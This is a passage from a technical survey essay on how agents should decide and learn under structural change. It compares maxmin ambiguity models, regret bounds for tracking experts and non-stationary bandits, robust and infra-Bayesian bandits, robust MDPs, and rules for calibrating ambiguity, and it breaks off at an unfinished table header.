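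The agent's worst case always runs counter to the evidence so far. When the signals favour red, the agent plans as if the urn were more likely to be blue than its other priors suggest, and it does the reverse when they favour blue. No single prior about a fixed urn would produce this behaviour. The machine example has the same problem, and Hansen and Sargent's complaint applies here too.

Epstein and Ji defend consistency as a sensible guide for an agent that expects no surprises. They accept that surprises are inevitable, but know of no convincing theory of how an agent should prepare for something it can't describe, so they advise it to make a new plan when a surprise occurs. This is a large concession for structural change, because the guarantee of consistency covers only changes already in the agent's set.

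### Whether the worst case is too bad

A maxmin agent expects the harmful distortion at every date. If h is −0.2 for 200 periods, the shocks add up to −40 on average, although their sum has a standard deviation of only 14 under the baseline. The agent plans for this total even though the baseline probability of a sum that low or lower is about 0.2 per cent. If the true distortion varied within the same limits, it would often do no harm, since good and bad distortions would partly cancel.

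Anderson and colleagues reply that the agent should fear only models that its data could plausibly have failed to rule out. They work out the worst-case model for each θ and calculate how often a statistician with the available data would confuse it with the baseline. With 200 quarters of data, they regard worst-case distortions somewhat below 0.2 as hard to detect and 0.4 as easy. This method still requires choosing an acceptable error rate, but it is better than choosing θ directly, because the same θ can imply a mild fear in one problem and an extreme one in another.

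The reply works less well for a change that hasn't happened yet than for errors that may already be in the model. In the earlier example of a mean that jumps by two standard deviations, the entropy is 2 per period, a hundred times that of a shift of 0.2. Five observations after the jump would cut the error rate to about 1 per cent, so by this standard the agent need not guard against it, even though the data from before the jump contain no evidence against it. The reply also doesn't cover changes in volatility, because in continuous time a finite entropy permits only changes in the drift.

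The agent could instead include the jump among its structured models. But if Gₜ then contains a distortion of −2 at every date, the worst case is a shift of −2 at every date rather than one jump at an unknown time. For the worst case to be a single jump, the agent has to limit how often jumps can occur, and it has little basis for choosing that limit if its data contain no jumps.

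## The view that guarantees should replace beliefs about change

Learning theorists allow the environment to change in any way, including by sudden jumps, and prove a bound on the learner's regret. The bound depends on how much the environment changes and does not require a correct prior.

### Tracking the best expert

Suppose a learner consults d forecasters, called experts, in each of T rounds, and gives each a weight. Each expert then has a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner's loss is the weighted average of these losses. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, compared the learner with the best sequence of experts in hindsight, which may switch experts several times.

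Their fixed-share algorithm adjusts the weights in two steps. It multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is the expert's latest loss and η sets the speed of learning, and rescales the results to add up to one. It then shares a fraction α of the total equally among all experts:

new weight of expert j = (1 − α)vⱼ + α/d,

where vⱼ is the weight after the first step. Without the sharing step, an expert that did badly for thousands of rounds would have almost no weight left, and might need thousands more to recover after becoming the best.

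Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, give an explicit bound. If the best sequence consists of m stretches with one expert each, and the learner sets η and α accordingly, then

regret ≤ √( (Tm/2) × [ln d + ln(eT/m)] ).

With 10 experts, 10,000 rounds and four switches (so m = 5), the bound is 522, or about 0.05 per round. Consulting 1,000 experts instead of 10 raises it only to 623.

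The algorithm can perform the same calculation as a Bayesian update, but the justification is different. With two experts and α = 0.1, the sharing step is the same as allowing for a 5 per cent chance of a switch when updating beliefs about the switching machine, and e^(−ηℓ) takes the place of the likelihood. The Bayesian justifies the update by assuming that switches are random and have a known probability, whereas the regret bound holds even if an opponent chooses when they happen.

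The per-round bound falls to zero only if switches become rarer. If the best expert changes every 100 rounds, the bound is about 0.2 per round after 10,000 rounds and still about 0.2 after a million.

### Bandits with a budget for change

The learner's task is harder if it sees only the results of its own choices. In a multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, it picks one of K actions, or arms, in each round and observes only that arm's reward. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, let the expected rewards change at any time but limit the total change to a budget V. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and μₜ,ₖ is the expected reward of arm k in round t, the condition is

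Σₜ maxₖ |μₜ₊₁,ₖ − μₜ,ₖ| ≤ V.

The same budget allows a slow drift or a few large jumps. The benchmark is an oracle that picks the arm with the highest expected reward in each round. Besbes and colleagues prove that every policy has worst-case regret of at least order (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3), and that a simple policy achieves this up to a factor that grows slowly with K.

*Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) explains where the formula comes from. The argument divides the rounds into stretches of length n and, in each stretch, makes one arm better than the rest by about √(K/n), too little for the learner to detect reliably in n rounds. The learner then loses about √(Kn) per stretch, or T√(K/n) in total. Shorter stretches increase the total loss, but each new stretch uses another √(K/n) of the budget. The budget runs out when n is about K^(1/3) (T/V)^(2/3), which gives the stated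 regret.

The policy that achieves this order runs Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, and discards everything it has learned at fixed intervals. With two arms and 5,000 rounds, it restarts about every 157 rounds if the budget is 3 and about every 70 if the budget is 10. A longer memory would average out more noise but include more outdated rewards, the same trade-off that set the memory of the drifting-level agent.

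Regret per round is of the order of (KV/T)^(1/3). If V stays fixed, regret per round halves when the number of rounds grows eightfold. If change doesn't slow down, V grows in proportion to T and regret per round does not approach zero. Besbes and colleagues checked this by simulating two arms whose expected rewards rose and fell in waves. Total regret grew roughly as T^0.70 when V was fixed at 3, and as T^1.00 when V was 3T^0.9. The theoretical exponents are 0.67 and 0.97.

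The learner also needs to know the budget V to choose how often to restart. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) shows that this matters even if rewards contain no noise. One pull then reveals an arm's current reward, but the arm may improve while the learner isn't pulling it. The learner therefore has to keep giving up reward to check for improvements, and how often it should check depends on the budget. For some budgets, a policy that doesn't know the budget must have higher regret than one designed for it, by a factor of at least the order of (T/K)^(1/4), which is about 10 with 10,000 rounds per arm. The budget is thus another form of belief about change. It is less specific than a law of change, but the learner can't infer future budgets from past data any better than it can infer future shifts.

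### A fixed hypothesis with an adversary inside it

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, combines a regret guarantee with a credal set. The framework, now called robust bandits, consists of a set of arms, a set of outcomes, a known reward r(x, y) for each arm x and outcome y, and a set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis h assigns every arm x a credal set h(x) of distributions over outcomes. Before the first round, an adversary picks the true hypothesis h*, which then stays fixed and which the learner doesn't know. Each round has three steps:

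1. The learner chooses an arm xₜ.
2. The adversary sees this choice and picks any distribution from h*(xₜ).
3. The learner observes an outcome yₜ from that distribution and receives r(xₜ, yₜ).

The adversary can choose differently every time and respond to everything that has happened. The value of an arm is its lowest expected reward over h*(x), and v* is the highest value of any arm. Regret over T rounds is

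R_T = T v* − E[ Σ r(xₜ, yₜ) ].

The learner therefore competes with someone who knows h* and always plays the maxmin arm, but who can't foresee what the adversary will do.

Kosoy's example is a system of traffic lights. The expected total number of trips from one neighbourhood is steady, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. The total is part of the hypothesis, and the adversary picks the split. If one route had longer waits, in the worst case everyone would take it, so a maxmin controller can use the same timings at both junctions. It then only has to learn how heavy this traffic is compared with the cross traffic.

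The structure matches Epstein and Schneider's model, with h* as the learnable parameter and the credal sets as its multiple likelihoods, but the learner needs high rewards rather than the truth about h*. We can treat the changing urns as a robust bandit with two arms, a $100 bet on black and a $100 bet on white. If the coin ball is black, the bet on black is worth at least $40 and the bet on white at least $20. A white coin ball reverses these values, so v* is $40 in both cases.

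Now suppose that the coin ball is white but 55 per cent of the draws are black. Epstein and Schneider's agent wrongly becomes sure that the coin ball is black. A robust learner that bets on black can't tell the colour either, but this doesn't hurt it, because it earns $55 a round and has no regret. If later administrators put in so few black balls that its bets earn less than $40 a round over a long stretch, the learner can infer from those draws that the coin ball is white and switch.

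Kosoy's algorithm uses the same idea. It keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the record, picks the one with the highest worst-case value, and plays the best arm for that hypothesis. If the outcomes keep fitting, the average reward is at least that value, which is at least v*. Otherwise, the learner can exclude the hypothesis and others like it. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret grows as √T, so regret per round goes to zero.

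Regret vanishes here but not in a bandit whose budget grows with T, even though the adversary may change the distribution every round in both, because the benchmarks differ. The benchmark here is v*, a fixed worst-case value, whereas Besbes and colleagues use an oracle that earns the best available reward in each round.

Kosoy's result requires hypotheses that consist of equations about the expected outcome, such as an equation for the total number of trips. Hypotheses that give only an inequality, for example that an arm's expected reward is at least 0.4, often lead to poor bounds if the learner sees only the reward.

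### When the learner can compute its choices

A learner with a good bound may still need an impractical amount of computation. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, by Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak, identifies a case in which the computation is practical. In this case, the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis restricts the expected outcome y for arm x by equations of the form Cy + Bx + d = 0. The equations must also not become nearly tangent to the edge of the outcome ball.

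Kosoy and Pathak's simpler algorithm plays one arm for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes, which reduces the noise to about 1/√n. A block that agrees with earlier data adds about √n to the regret. One that conflicts with it can add up to n, but there can be only about log n of these, because each provides a lot of new information. Total regret over T rounds is therefore about n log n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is near T^(2/3) and then grows as T^(2/3). Their better algorithm ends a block as soon as the outcomes differ enough from its predictions, which reduces regret to √T. Both run in polynomial time, and no algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

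Small generalisations make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time learner exists unless P = NP. One is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list. This case arises naturally. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor observes each month which of three symptoms a patient has, so there are eight possible outcomes. The problem is also NP-hard if the arms fill a general polytope, or if the equations multiply the arm, the outcome and the unknown parameters together. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even for someone who knows h*. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy once h* is known, but learning is still hard. These results describe how the amount of computation grows with the size of the problem, so they don't rule out small applications.

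### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy helped develop, is a decision theory for agents whose hypotheses may be sets of distributions. It ranks plans by their worst case. Under its distinctive update rule, the agent records, for each distribution in its set, the value it expected from events that observation has since ruled out.

This keeps the agent's plans consistent. An ordinary maxmin agent plans to keep the earlier $100 bet that two attempts with the same success rate, 0.4 or 0.6, give the same result, but sells it for $45 after the first attempt. An infra-Bayesian agent that sees the first attempt succeed still counts what the bet would have been worth had it failed, weighted by the chance of failure. That is 0.6 × 0.6 × $100 = $36 if the rate is 0.4, and $16 if it is 0.6. Keeping the bet is therefore worth $52 at either rate. Selling is worth 0.4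 × $45 + $36 = $54 at the lower rate but only 0.6 × $45 + $16 = $43 at the higher one, so the agent keeps the bet because its worst case is better. Unlike a rectangular set, this rule adds no processes that the agent considers impossible. But it breaks Epstein and Seo's condition that an agent should ignore what could have happened but didn't.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They began by checking that it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent when its set contains a single distribution.

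Aryal and colleagues test lawless change with two arms that get new success rates at every step, the first always between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Some of the Bayesian agents pick the first arm and can average as little as 0.3. However, Aryal and colleagues gave each Bayesian agent a prior that put all its weight on one extreme combination of rates. As they acknowledge, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pick the second arm, so the test shows only that a bad prior can do harm.

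Another task was Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box, which contains $1. The agent made the best choice at every level of predictor accuracy, leaving the second box when accuracy was above 55 per cent. The agent already knew the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

Learning does occur in the "trap bandit". One arm succeeds with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The Bayesian agents assign a probability to the world being risky, but the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't. Greedy agents choose the arm with the higher expected reward, and Thompson agents choose according to a random draw from their beliefs.

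| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Agent's prior chance of risk | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson Bayesian | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson Bayesian | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
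| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Thompson Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent matches a greedy Bayesian with the right prior in mostly risky worlds, but its caution gives it higher regret in mostly safe ones. These regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. On those figures, the better arm gains 0.4 per pull in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so a greedy Bayesian would start out cautious if its prior chance of risk were above 4 per cent. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore outperforms a greedy Bayesian only when that Bayesian is confident in a wrong prior. It also does better at the median than the Thompson Bayesian with the right prior, whose random draws lead it to pull the trapped arm more often.

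A small finite test like this can show that the update rule works in practice and how much an agent loses by being cautious in a known setting, but not how the method would perform with many states or hypotheses. The trap bandit also doesn't test structural change, because each world stays the same throughout a run.

### Nature that chooses once or at every step

In a bandit, today's action doesn't affect tomorrow's options. A Markov decision process adds a state, such as the position of a robot. The agent takes an action a in state s, receives a reward and moves to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′). In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows only that the transition probabilities lie in a given set, and it maximises its worst-case discounted reward against an imagined opponent called nature.

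The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) distinguishes two versions of the problem. In the static version, nature must make the same choice every time the agent takes the same action in the same state, which suits an aircraft whose mass is unknown but constant. In the dynamic version, nature can choose again at every step, which suits structural change that follows no law.

The two versions give the same guaranteed value if nature can choose the probabilities for each pair of state and action independently. Grand-Clément (2024) calls this condition sa-rectangularity in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Garud Iyengar proved the equivalence in 2005. If the agent's policy depends only on the current state, nature faces the same problem whenever that state recurs. Its most harmful choice is therefore the same each time, and being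 free to change that choice does not lower the guaranteed value.

The result can be misleading when the actions have something in common. In an example from Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, one action leads from a starting state to a good state with probability p and otherwise to a bad one, and the other action reverses these probabilities. The good state pays 1, the bad state pays nothing, and both lead back to the start. Suppose that p is either 0 or 1:

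- If p never changes, one attempt reveals which action works, and the agent reaches the good state on every later visit.
- If nature picks p again before each visit, the agent can do no better than toss a coin, which succeeds half the time.
- If nature can pick separately for each action, it can make both lead to the bad state, and the agent is guaranteed nothing, whether nature chooses once or every time.

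Only the last case is sa-rectangular. It makes fixed and renewed choice equivalent by adding a possibility that the agent knows to be false, which leaves the agent nothing useful to learn. An agent that plans with such a set therefore behaves the same way whether its environment is unknown but fixed or still changing.

Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson note in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) that the best policy against a fixed nature may depend on past observations, and that finding it is NP-hard. They restrict themselves to policies that depend only on the current state, and search for the worst fixed models one at a time. On standard tests, their method did about as well as the leading methods that let nature choose a new model at every step. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that the information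 available to nature when it chooses can also change the problem.

### Whether the worst case is too low a standard

A learner can have no regret and still do badly if its benchmark is low. In the extreme case where every credal set contains every distribution, v* is the reward that the best arm yields in its worst outcome, and the learner satisfies the guarantee without learning anything. Kosoy accepts a weaker notion of regret in order to assume less about the environment.

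The benchmark depends partly on which options the learner considers. In the changing-urn example, suppose the learner tosses a fair coin to pick a colour after the administrator has filled the urn. The learner then wins half the time whatever the urn contains. If the coin toss counts as an arm, v* rises from $40 to $50.

With few arms, the learner can also keep the worst-case guarantee without giving up better rewards. If the two arms with rates from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.4 to 0.8 stay at 0.7 and 0.4 for good, the infra-Bayesian agent keeps earning 0.4 per round. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an adversary might be making the first arm look attractive as a trap. But Exp3 would move to the first arm, and its average reward would approach 0.7. If the first arm were a trap, Exp3 would still average at least 0.4 per round, minus a shortfall that shrinks roughly as 1/√T over T rounds.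 The objection is therefore strong against an agent that has few options and plans only for the worst case. It is weaker when there are infinitely many arms and rewards don't vary smoothly between them, as with the traffic lights, because Exp3's guarantee no longer applies.

Another response is to measure regret against someone who knows the true process. Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, study an agent that sees signals about which of two states is true but doesn't know how reliable the signals are. Under maxmin, the worst case is that they are worthless, so the agent ignores them. An agent that minimises its worst-case regret must use them, because ignoring good signals would also cause regret. With two equally likely states, one signal and squared error, it moves its belief from 1/2 to 3/4, halfway between the right answers for a worthless signal and a perfect one.

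If nature can make the signals less reliable as their number n grows, some regret remains no matter how many the agent sees. If their reliability is fixed and they are even slightly informative, the agent eventually learns the state. Its error shrinks like e^(−C√n), for some constant C, which is slower than the exponential rate in n for someone who knew the reliability. This is a good answer for a process that is unknown but stable. It doesn't cover signals whose reliability keeps changing within the sample, because Che and colleagues assume that all n signals come from the same process.

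## Whether the law of change can be learned, and how much imprecision is left

On all four positions, an agent can learn a parameter's value during a long stable stretch. The positions differ on whether it can also learn how one stretch leads to the next. Bayesians argue that past changes are evidence about future ones, just as past draws from an urn are evidence about its contents. Even Tabor, in *Rational Expectations Under Knightian Uncertainty*, accepts this if one fixed distribution generates every regime's value.

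### What six regimes can teach

Suppose a record contains six regimes, each long enough for the agent to estimate its value almost exactly, and the six values have a standard deviation of s. If the values came from one distribution, the agent knows the average of that distribution to within a standard error of s/√6, or about 0.41s. The next regime's value still varies around that average by about s, so the agent's forecast of it has a standard error of √(s² + s²/6) = 1.08s. Not knowing the average therefore adds only 8 per cent to the error. More regimes would reduce that part of the error, but the next value would still vary by about s.

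The agent also has to estimate s from the same six values. If the distribution is normal, allowing for this widens the 95 per cent range for the next value from ±1.96s to ±2.78s. With 60 regimes, the range would be ±2.02s. On these assumptions, the agent comes close to knowing the law after only six regimes, which is a strong argument for a single prior.

Much of this precision comes from assuming a normal distribution. Without that assumption, the agent still knows that each of seven values from one distribution is equally likely to be the highest, and equally likely to be the lowest. The chance that the seventh regime falls outside the range of the first six is therefore 2/7, or 29 per cent. The agent would need 39 past regimes to reduce this chance to 5 per cent.

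The timing of breaks is no easier to learn. If the five breaks between six regimes happened over 60 years at a constant average rate, a conventional 95 per cent interval for the average time between breaks runs from about 5 to 37 years.

### Three replies to the Bayesian argument

Real records often contain even fewer regimes. Tabor cites Atsushi Inoue, Barbara Rossi and Yiru Wang, who find that the link between US inflation and unemployment has weakened since the early 1980s, by 68 per cent in the last two decades, and that it began to recover during the pandemic. An economist could count this as two or three regimes, or as one slow drift and a reversal. Either way, four decades of data contain very few examples of change.

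The distribution of regime values may also change. Suppose the first three regimes came from one distribution and the last three from another whose average is higher by s, the spread between regimes. The difference between the two sample averages has a standard error of √(s²/3 + s²/3) = 0.82s, so the shift would typically be only 1.2 standard errors. The agent would need about 16 regimes, eight on each side, for the shift to typically reach two standard errors. Even then, it would have learned about only one change in the law, which is not enough to learn how the law changes.

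A Bayesian can put a further prior on how the law of change itself varies, but each higher level must also be learned, and from fewer examples. Ten thousand observations may contain six regimes but only two eras with different laws of change, which provide almost no information about how the law varies.

Despite this regress, the agent can still trust the old law partly. It can suppose that the next value comes from the old distribution with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise could come from any distribution. If ε is 0.1, the agent's probabilities for any event in the next regime span a range of 0.1, whereas an agent that had learned nothing from past regimes might have a range of 1. After six similar regimes, this seems more sensible than trusting the old law completely or ignoring it. But ε describes how often laws of change fail, and a record with at most one such failure contains little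 evidence about that.

Tabor defends the idea of unforeseeable change by arguing that even if shifts followed a random process, future values would be unknowable as long as each regime had new parameters. An agent might then learn how often shifts happen without learning what the new parameters will be.

### Changes that no finite record reveals

The Bayesian argument also assumes that the agent can see that regimes exist. Epstein and Schneider note that independent draws from changing distributions can still have frequencies that settle down. For examples they cite *Rational belief structures and rational belief equilibria* (Nielsen, 1996), which identifies a set of stable non-stationary processes called SIDS processes. They add that no finite sample can distinguish a large class of such processes from a fixed one.

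The changing urns show how this can happen. Suppose the coin ball is black. Before the first draw, someone tosses a fair coin once for every future urn and lists the results. The administrator adds three black balls to an urn for heads and one for tails. The chance of drawing black is then 4/5 from some urns and 2/5 from others. Once the list exists, the process is not stationary, because each urn has its own definite composition.

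To someone who hasn't seen the list, each draw is black with probability ½ × 4/5 + ½ × 2/5 = 3/5, independently of the others. A fixed urn with three black balls out of five would give every possible record of draws the same probability as the changing urns do. A test that wrongly rejects this fixed urn 5 per cent of the time therefore also rejects the changing urns 5 per cent of the time, averaged over all possible lists, so it detects change no better than a random guess. The change still matters to anyone who has the list. If a bet that pays $100 on black always costs $60, that person can buy it when the chance of black is 4/5 and sell it when the chance is 2/5, for an average gain of $20 a draw.

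Bayesians can accept all this. If coin tosses produced the list, someone who hasn't seen it loses nothing by using a probability of 3/5 for every draw, and the hidden changes are ordinary risk. Defenders of lasting ambiguity can reply that the past draws don't show that coin tosses produced the list or that the rest of the list will look like the part already used. The next 50 urns might all contain one added black ball, and 1,000 past draws couldn't rule this out. Similarly, past data can't establish what the rest of the unknown sequence in Ilut and Schneider's business-cycle model will look like.

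Given this result, a Bayesian can't cite stable frequencies as proof of a fixed law, and an agent that fears undetectable change can't cite the record as evidence that the change is happening.

### Inference when every draw may differ

Past draws contain information even if every draw has its own distribution. Cheng (2026), in *Improving Robust Decisions with Data*, studies a maxmin agent for whom each candidate model is a sequence of independent distributions, one for each past and future draw. Because the draws are independent, updating a candidate by Bayes' rule doesn't change its predictions for later draws. The agent can therefore benefit from data only by using it to discard candidates, and Cheng asks which ones it can safely discard.

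Selecting models by likelihood can rule out the true one. In Cheng's example, a streaming service knows that either every viewer likes a film with probability 1/3, or each viewer's probability of liking it is 3/5 or 1, in an unknown pattern. The true probability is 1/3, and a third of viewers like the film. One false candidate assigns probability 1 to every viewer who liked it and 3/5 to every viewer who didn't. For every three viewers, one of whom liked the film, the data have probability 1 × (2/5)² = 0.160 under this candidate and 1/3 × (2/3)² = 0.148 under the truth. This small advantage compounds with more viewers. After 90, the data are just over ten times as probable under the false candidate, so a likelihood-ratio test with α = 0.1 discards the truth.

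The service can do worse by using its data in this way. A prominent recommendation yields 2 if a viewer likes the film and −1 otherwise, while a modest one yields 1/2 or 0. Without data, the service's worst case is a 1/3 chance that a viewer likes the film, so it chooses the modest recommendation, which yields 1/6 on average. After discarding the truth, it treats 3/5 as the worst case and switches to the prominent recommendation, which yields 0 on average. It discards the truth because the false candidate has a free parameter for each viewer and can fit the noise. For the same reason, Epstein and Schneider's agent becomes sure that the coin ball is black when it is white and 55 per cent of the draws are black.

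Cheng's remedy is for the agent to keep every candidate whose average probability over the sample is close to the observed frequency. By the law of large numbers, the agent almost surely keeps the true candidate if the sample is large enough. In the film example, no pattern of 3/5 and 1 can average 1/3, so the service discards all the false candidates. For small samples, Cheng extends the usual confidence intervals, which assume identical draws, so that the agent keeps the true candidate with a chosen probability.

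For the changing urns, this method is more cautious than Epstein and Schneider's likelihood test, so that it does not rule out the truth. A long-run share of 70 per cent black is possible only if the coin ball is black, but 55 per cent is possible with either colour. With a share of 55 per cent, the chance of black at the next draw can be anywhere from 1/5 to 4/5, whereas their test would leave only 2/5 to 4/5.

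Even if the agent never rules out the truth, more data can lead it to a worse decision. Suppose it can take a bet that pays $100 on black or one that pays $105 on white. Before any draws, it allows for both coin-ball colours, so the worst-case expected payoffs are $20 for black and $21 for white, and it chooses white. A long record with 70 per cent black then raises the worst case for black to $40, and the agent switches. If the next urn has a 2/5 chance of black, the expected payoff is $40 from the new bet, compared with $63 from the old one.

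Cheng proves that this can't happen when all the options do better under the same outcomes, as both recommendations do. In general, improvement is guaranteed only if the data completely identify the true sequence. They usually can't, because many candidate sequences are the same for all past draws but differ for future ones.

In a model by Reshidi and colleagues, ambiguity can persist if the agent updates every candidate by Bayes' rule. Cheng applies his method to this model and finds that all the ambiguity vanishes in the long run. An agent's ambiguity can therefore last because of how the agent updates, even if its data could resolve it. But past draws cannot resolve the ambiguity about the next administrator, because no way of sorting them connects them to that administrator's choice.

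### How much imprecision builds up in a drifting level

With the changing urns, an administrator's choice affects only one draw. When a hidden level drifts, each unknown change carries over to the next period, so ambiguity can build up. How much it builds up depends on how quickly the agent forgets.

A simple extension of the earlier drifting-level model shows this. It is an illustration constructed here, not a model from the literature. Before each observation, the level now receives an unknown push d as well as its random step w:

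xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + dₜ + wₜ, with −a ≤ dₜ ≤ a, and yₜ = xₜ + vₜ.

No probability law governs the pushes. The agent treats every possible path of pushes as a separate theory, and rejects none of them. Within each theory it knows the pushes, so it can use the ordinary filter:

new estimate = (1 − K)(old estimate + d) + Ky.

All the theories use the same observation y, so their estimates differ only through the first term. Let H be the half-width of the set of estimates, the distance from its middle to either end. The next push can add a to this distance, and the observation then shrinks the total by the factor 1 − K:

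new H = (1 − K)(H + a).

H stops changing when H = (1 − K)(H + a), which gives

H = a(1 − K)/K.

The half-width is about 9.5a when K is 0.095 and 2.7a when K is 0.27, the right value if the random steps have a tenth of the variance of the noise. The agent's forecasts of the next observation cover a slightly wider range, because one more push comes before that observation. Their half-width is a/K, which is 10.5a for the smaller K and 3.7a for the larger.

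The half-width is the largest push, a, multiplied by the average age of the data, because an observation made j periods ago could be out of date by as much as ja. The average age is (1 − K)/K, with each observation weighted by its influence on the estimate. A learner that forgets faster faces less ambiguity because it relies on more recent data.

An agent that never forgets has the opposite problem. Its ambiguity grows as it collects more data, because its data get older on average. Suppose it believes that the level has no random steps, so that apart from the pushes it would average its whole record. After t observations, the average age is (t − 1)/2 and the half-width is a(t − 1)/2, which is 50a after 101 observations and 500a after 1,001.

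Forgetting faster makes an estimate noisier, because it relies on fewer observations. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and the random steps have variance 0.01. With no pushes, the mean squared error of the estimate is 0.095 if K is 0.095 and 0.167 if K is 0.27. But if a push of 0.1, the size of a typical random step, could come in the same direction every time, the worst-case errors are 1.00 and 0.24. No constant K brings the worst-case error much below 0.24. If the pushes are at most 0.01, the smaller K is still better, with a worst-case error of 0.10 against 0.17. How quickly an agent should forget therefore depends on the bound a on the pushes, which it can't learn from the record if the pushes follow no law.

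These widths are upper limits, because an agent could discard paths that fit the data badly, as a century of upward pushes at every date often would. Some ambiguity would remain, because the latest pushes affect the estimate most and there are few observations to test them against. Suppose a is 0.1, K is 0.095 and there were in fact no pushes. A theory with upward pushes in only the last ten periods moves the estimate by 0.60, almost two thirds of the full half-width of 0.95. Yet the data are typically only about 2.6 times less probable under this theory than under the true one. A lenient test would therefore keep many such theories, however long the record.

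### Rules for setting the width

The push example assumes a value for a, but any model with a credal set needs a way to choose such a number. Economists have proposed several rules, which differ in how much they rely on data.

Epstein and Schneider use a likelihood-ratio threshold for an investor who is unsure of the average return on shares. After t months, the investor's range for the average monthly return is the sample average plus or minus

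λ̄ + bσ/√t.

Here σ is the standard deviation of monthly returns, and b depends on the threshold α, with b equal to 1.96 if α is 0.15 and about 2.2 if α is 0.08. The first term, λ̄, covers influences that the investor expects never to understand, and it stays constant. The second term is statistical error, which shrinks as the record gets longer.

Epstein and Schneider try λ̄ = 0 and λ̄ = 0.1 per cent a month. The second value allows a lasting range 2.4 percentage points wide for the yearly return. Their data do not determine this choice, and it would be hard to check. With their volatility of 19 per cent a year and 79 years of returns, the statistical term is still about 4.2 percentage points a year on each side, compared with 1.2 for λ̄. The statistical term would take more than 900 years of returns to fall to 1.2 points. For any investor alive today, most of the range comes from having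 too little data, even if the lasting part is real.

Ilut and Schneider's rule of good-enough forecasts ties the width of the forecast range to volatility by setting a limit of about two standard deviations of the unknown part of productivity. This limit equals 2σ√ρ, where σ is the measured standard deviation of productivity and ρ is the share of its variance that people attribute to ambiguity. The data provide σ but not ρ, because productivity looks like the same noise whatever the share. The limit can therefore be anything from 0 to 2σ.

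"Good enough" is also a generous description, because the rule only requires an extreme forecast to be the best one occasionally. A forecaster who always used one of the extreme forecasts would have a mean squared error of (1 + 4ρ)σ². If ρ is a quarter, this is twice the error of someone who always predicted the average. As a further check, Ilut and Schneider compare the range of forecasts in their estimated model with disagreement among professional forecasters, and find similar sizes. This evidence is useful but indirect, since forecasters may agree with one another and still have little confidence in their forecasts.

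Ilut and Saijo (2015), in *Learning, Confidence, and Business Cycles*, make the width a multiple of the agent's estimation error. A firm in their model can't observe its own productivity, which drifts by a known law. It sees only its output, which also contains noise, and estimates productivity with the same kind of filter as above. If the estimate has variance Σ, the firm allows its forecast of next period's productivity to be wrong by up to

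ηρ√Σ,

where ρ is now the share of productivity that carries over to the next period, and η is a number that the modeller chooses. The rule comes from a limit on relative entropy. When Σ is large, data can't easily distinguish forecasts with different averages, so more of them fall within the limit.

This width is greater when the firm produces less, because noise makes up more of its output and the firm learns less from it. Suppose the noise and the firm's initial uncertainty both have variance 1. Using one unit of inputs reduces Σ to 0.5, while using half a unit reduces it only to 0.8, which makes the credal set 26 per cent wider. The ambiguity also does not average out across firms. If each of 1,000 firms could have average productivity up to 1 per cent lower than estimated, the average for the whole group could also be up to 1 per cent lower, whereas averaging would shrink independent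 random errors by a factor of about 32.

Under Ilut and Saijo's rule, an agent that learns and forgets faster has more ambiguity because its estimate is noisier, whereas in the push example it has less because its data are fresher. In the drifting-level model, where ρ is 1 and the noise has variance 1, √Σ is 0.31 when K is 0.095 and 0.52 when K is 0.27. The results differ because Ilut and Saijo's firms treat only their estimation error as ambiguous and have full confidence in the law of drift.

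That makes their rule less suitable for structural change. A firm that trusts the law already has a probability distribution for its estimation error, so it is unclear why it should refuse to use that distribution. And if productivity jumps in a way the law doesn't allow, the jump doesn't affect Σ, so the firm's credal set stays as narrow as before even though its model has failed.

Leippold, Trojani and Vanini choose their entropy bound directly, without tying it to data. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent tie theirs to data by limiting how easily a statistician could detect the worst case. Their bound tightens as the data record grows, but a longer record doesn't limit what an unforeseeable change can do.

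| Rule | What data determine | What remains free | Width as data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
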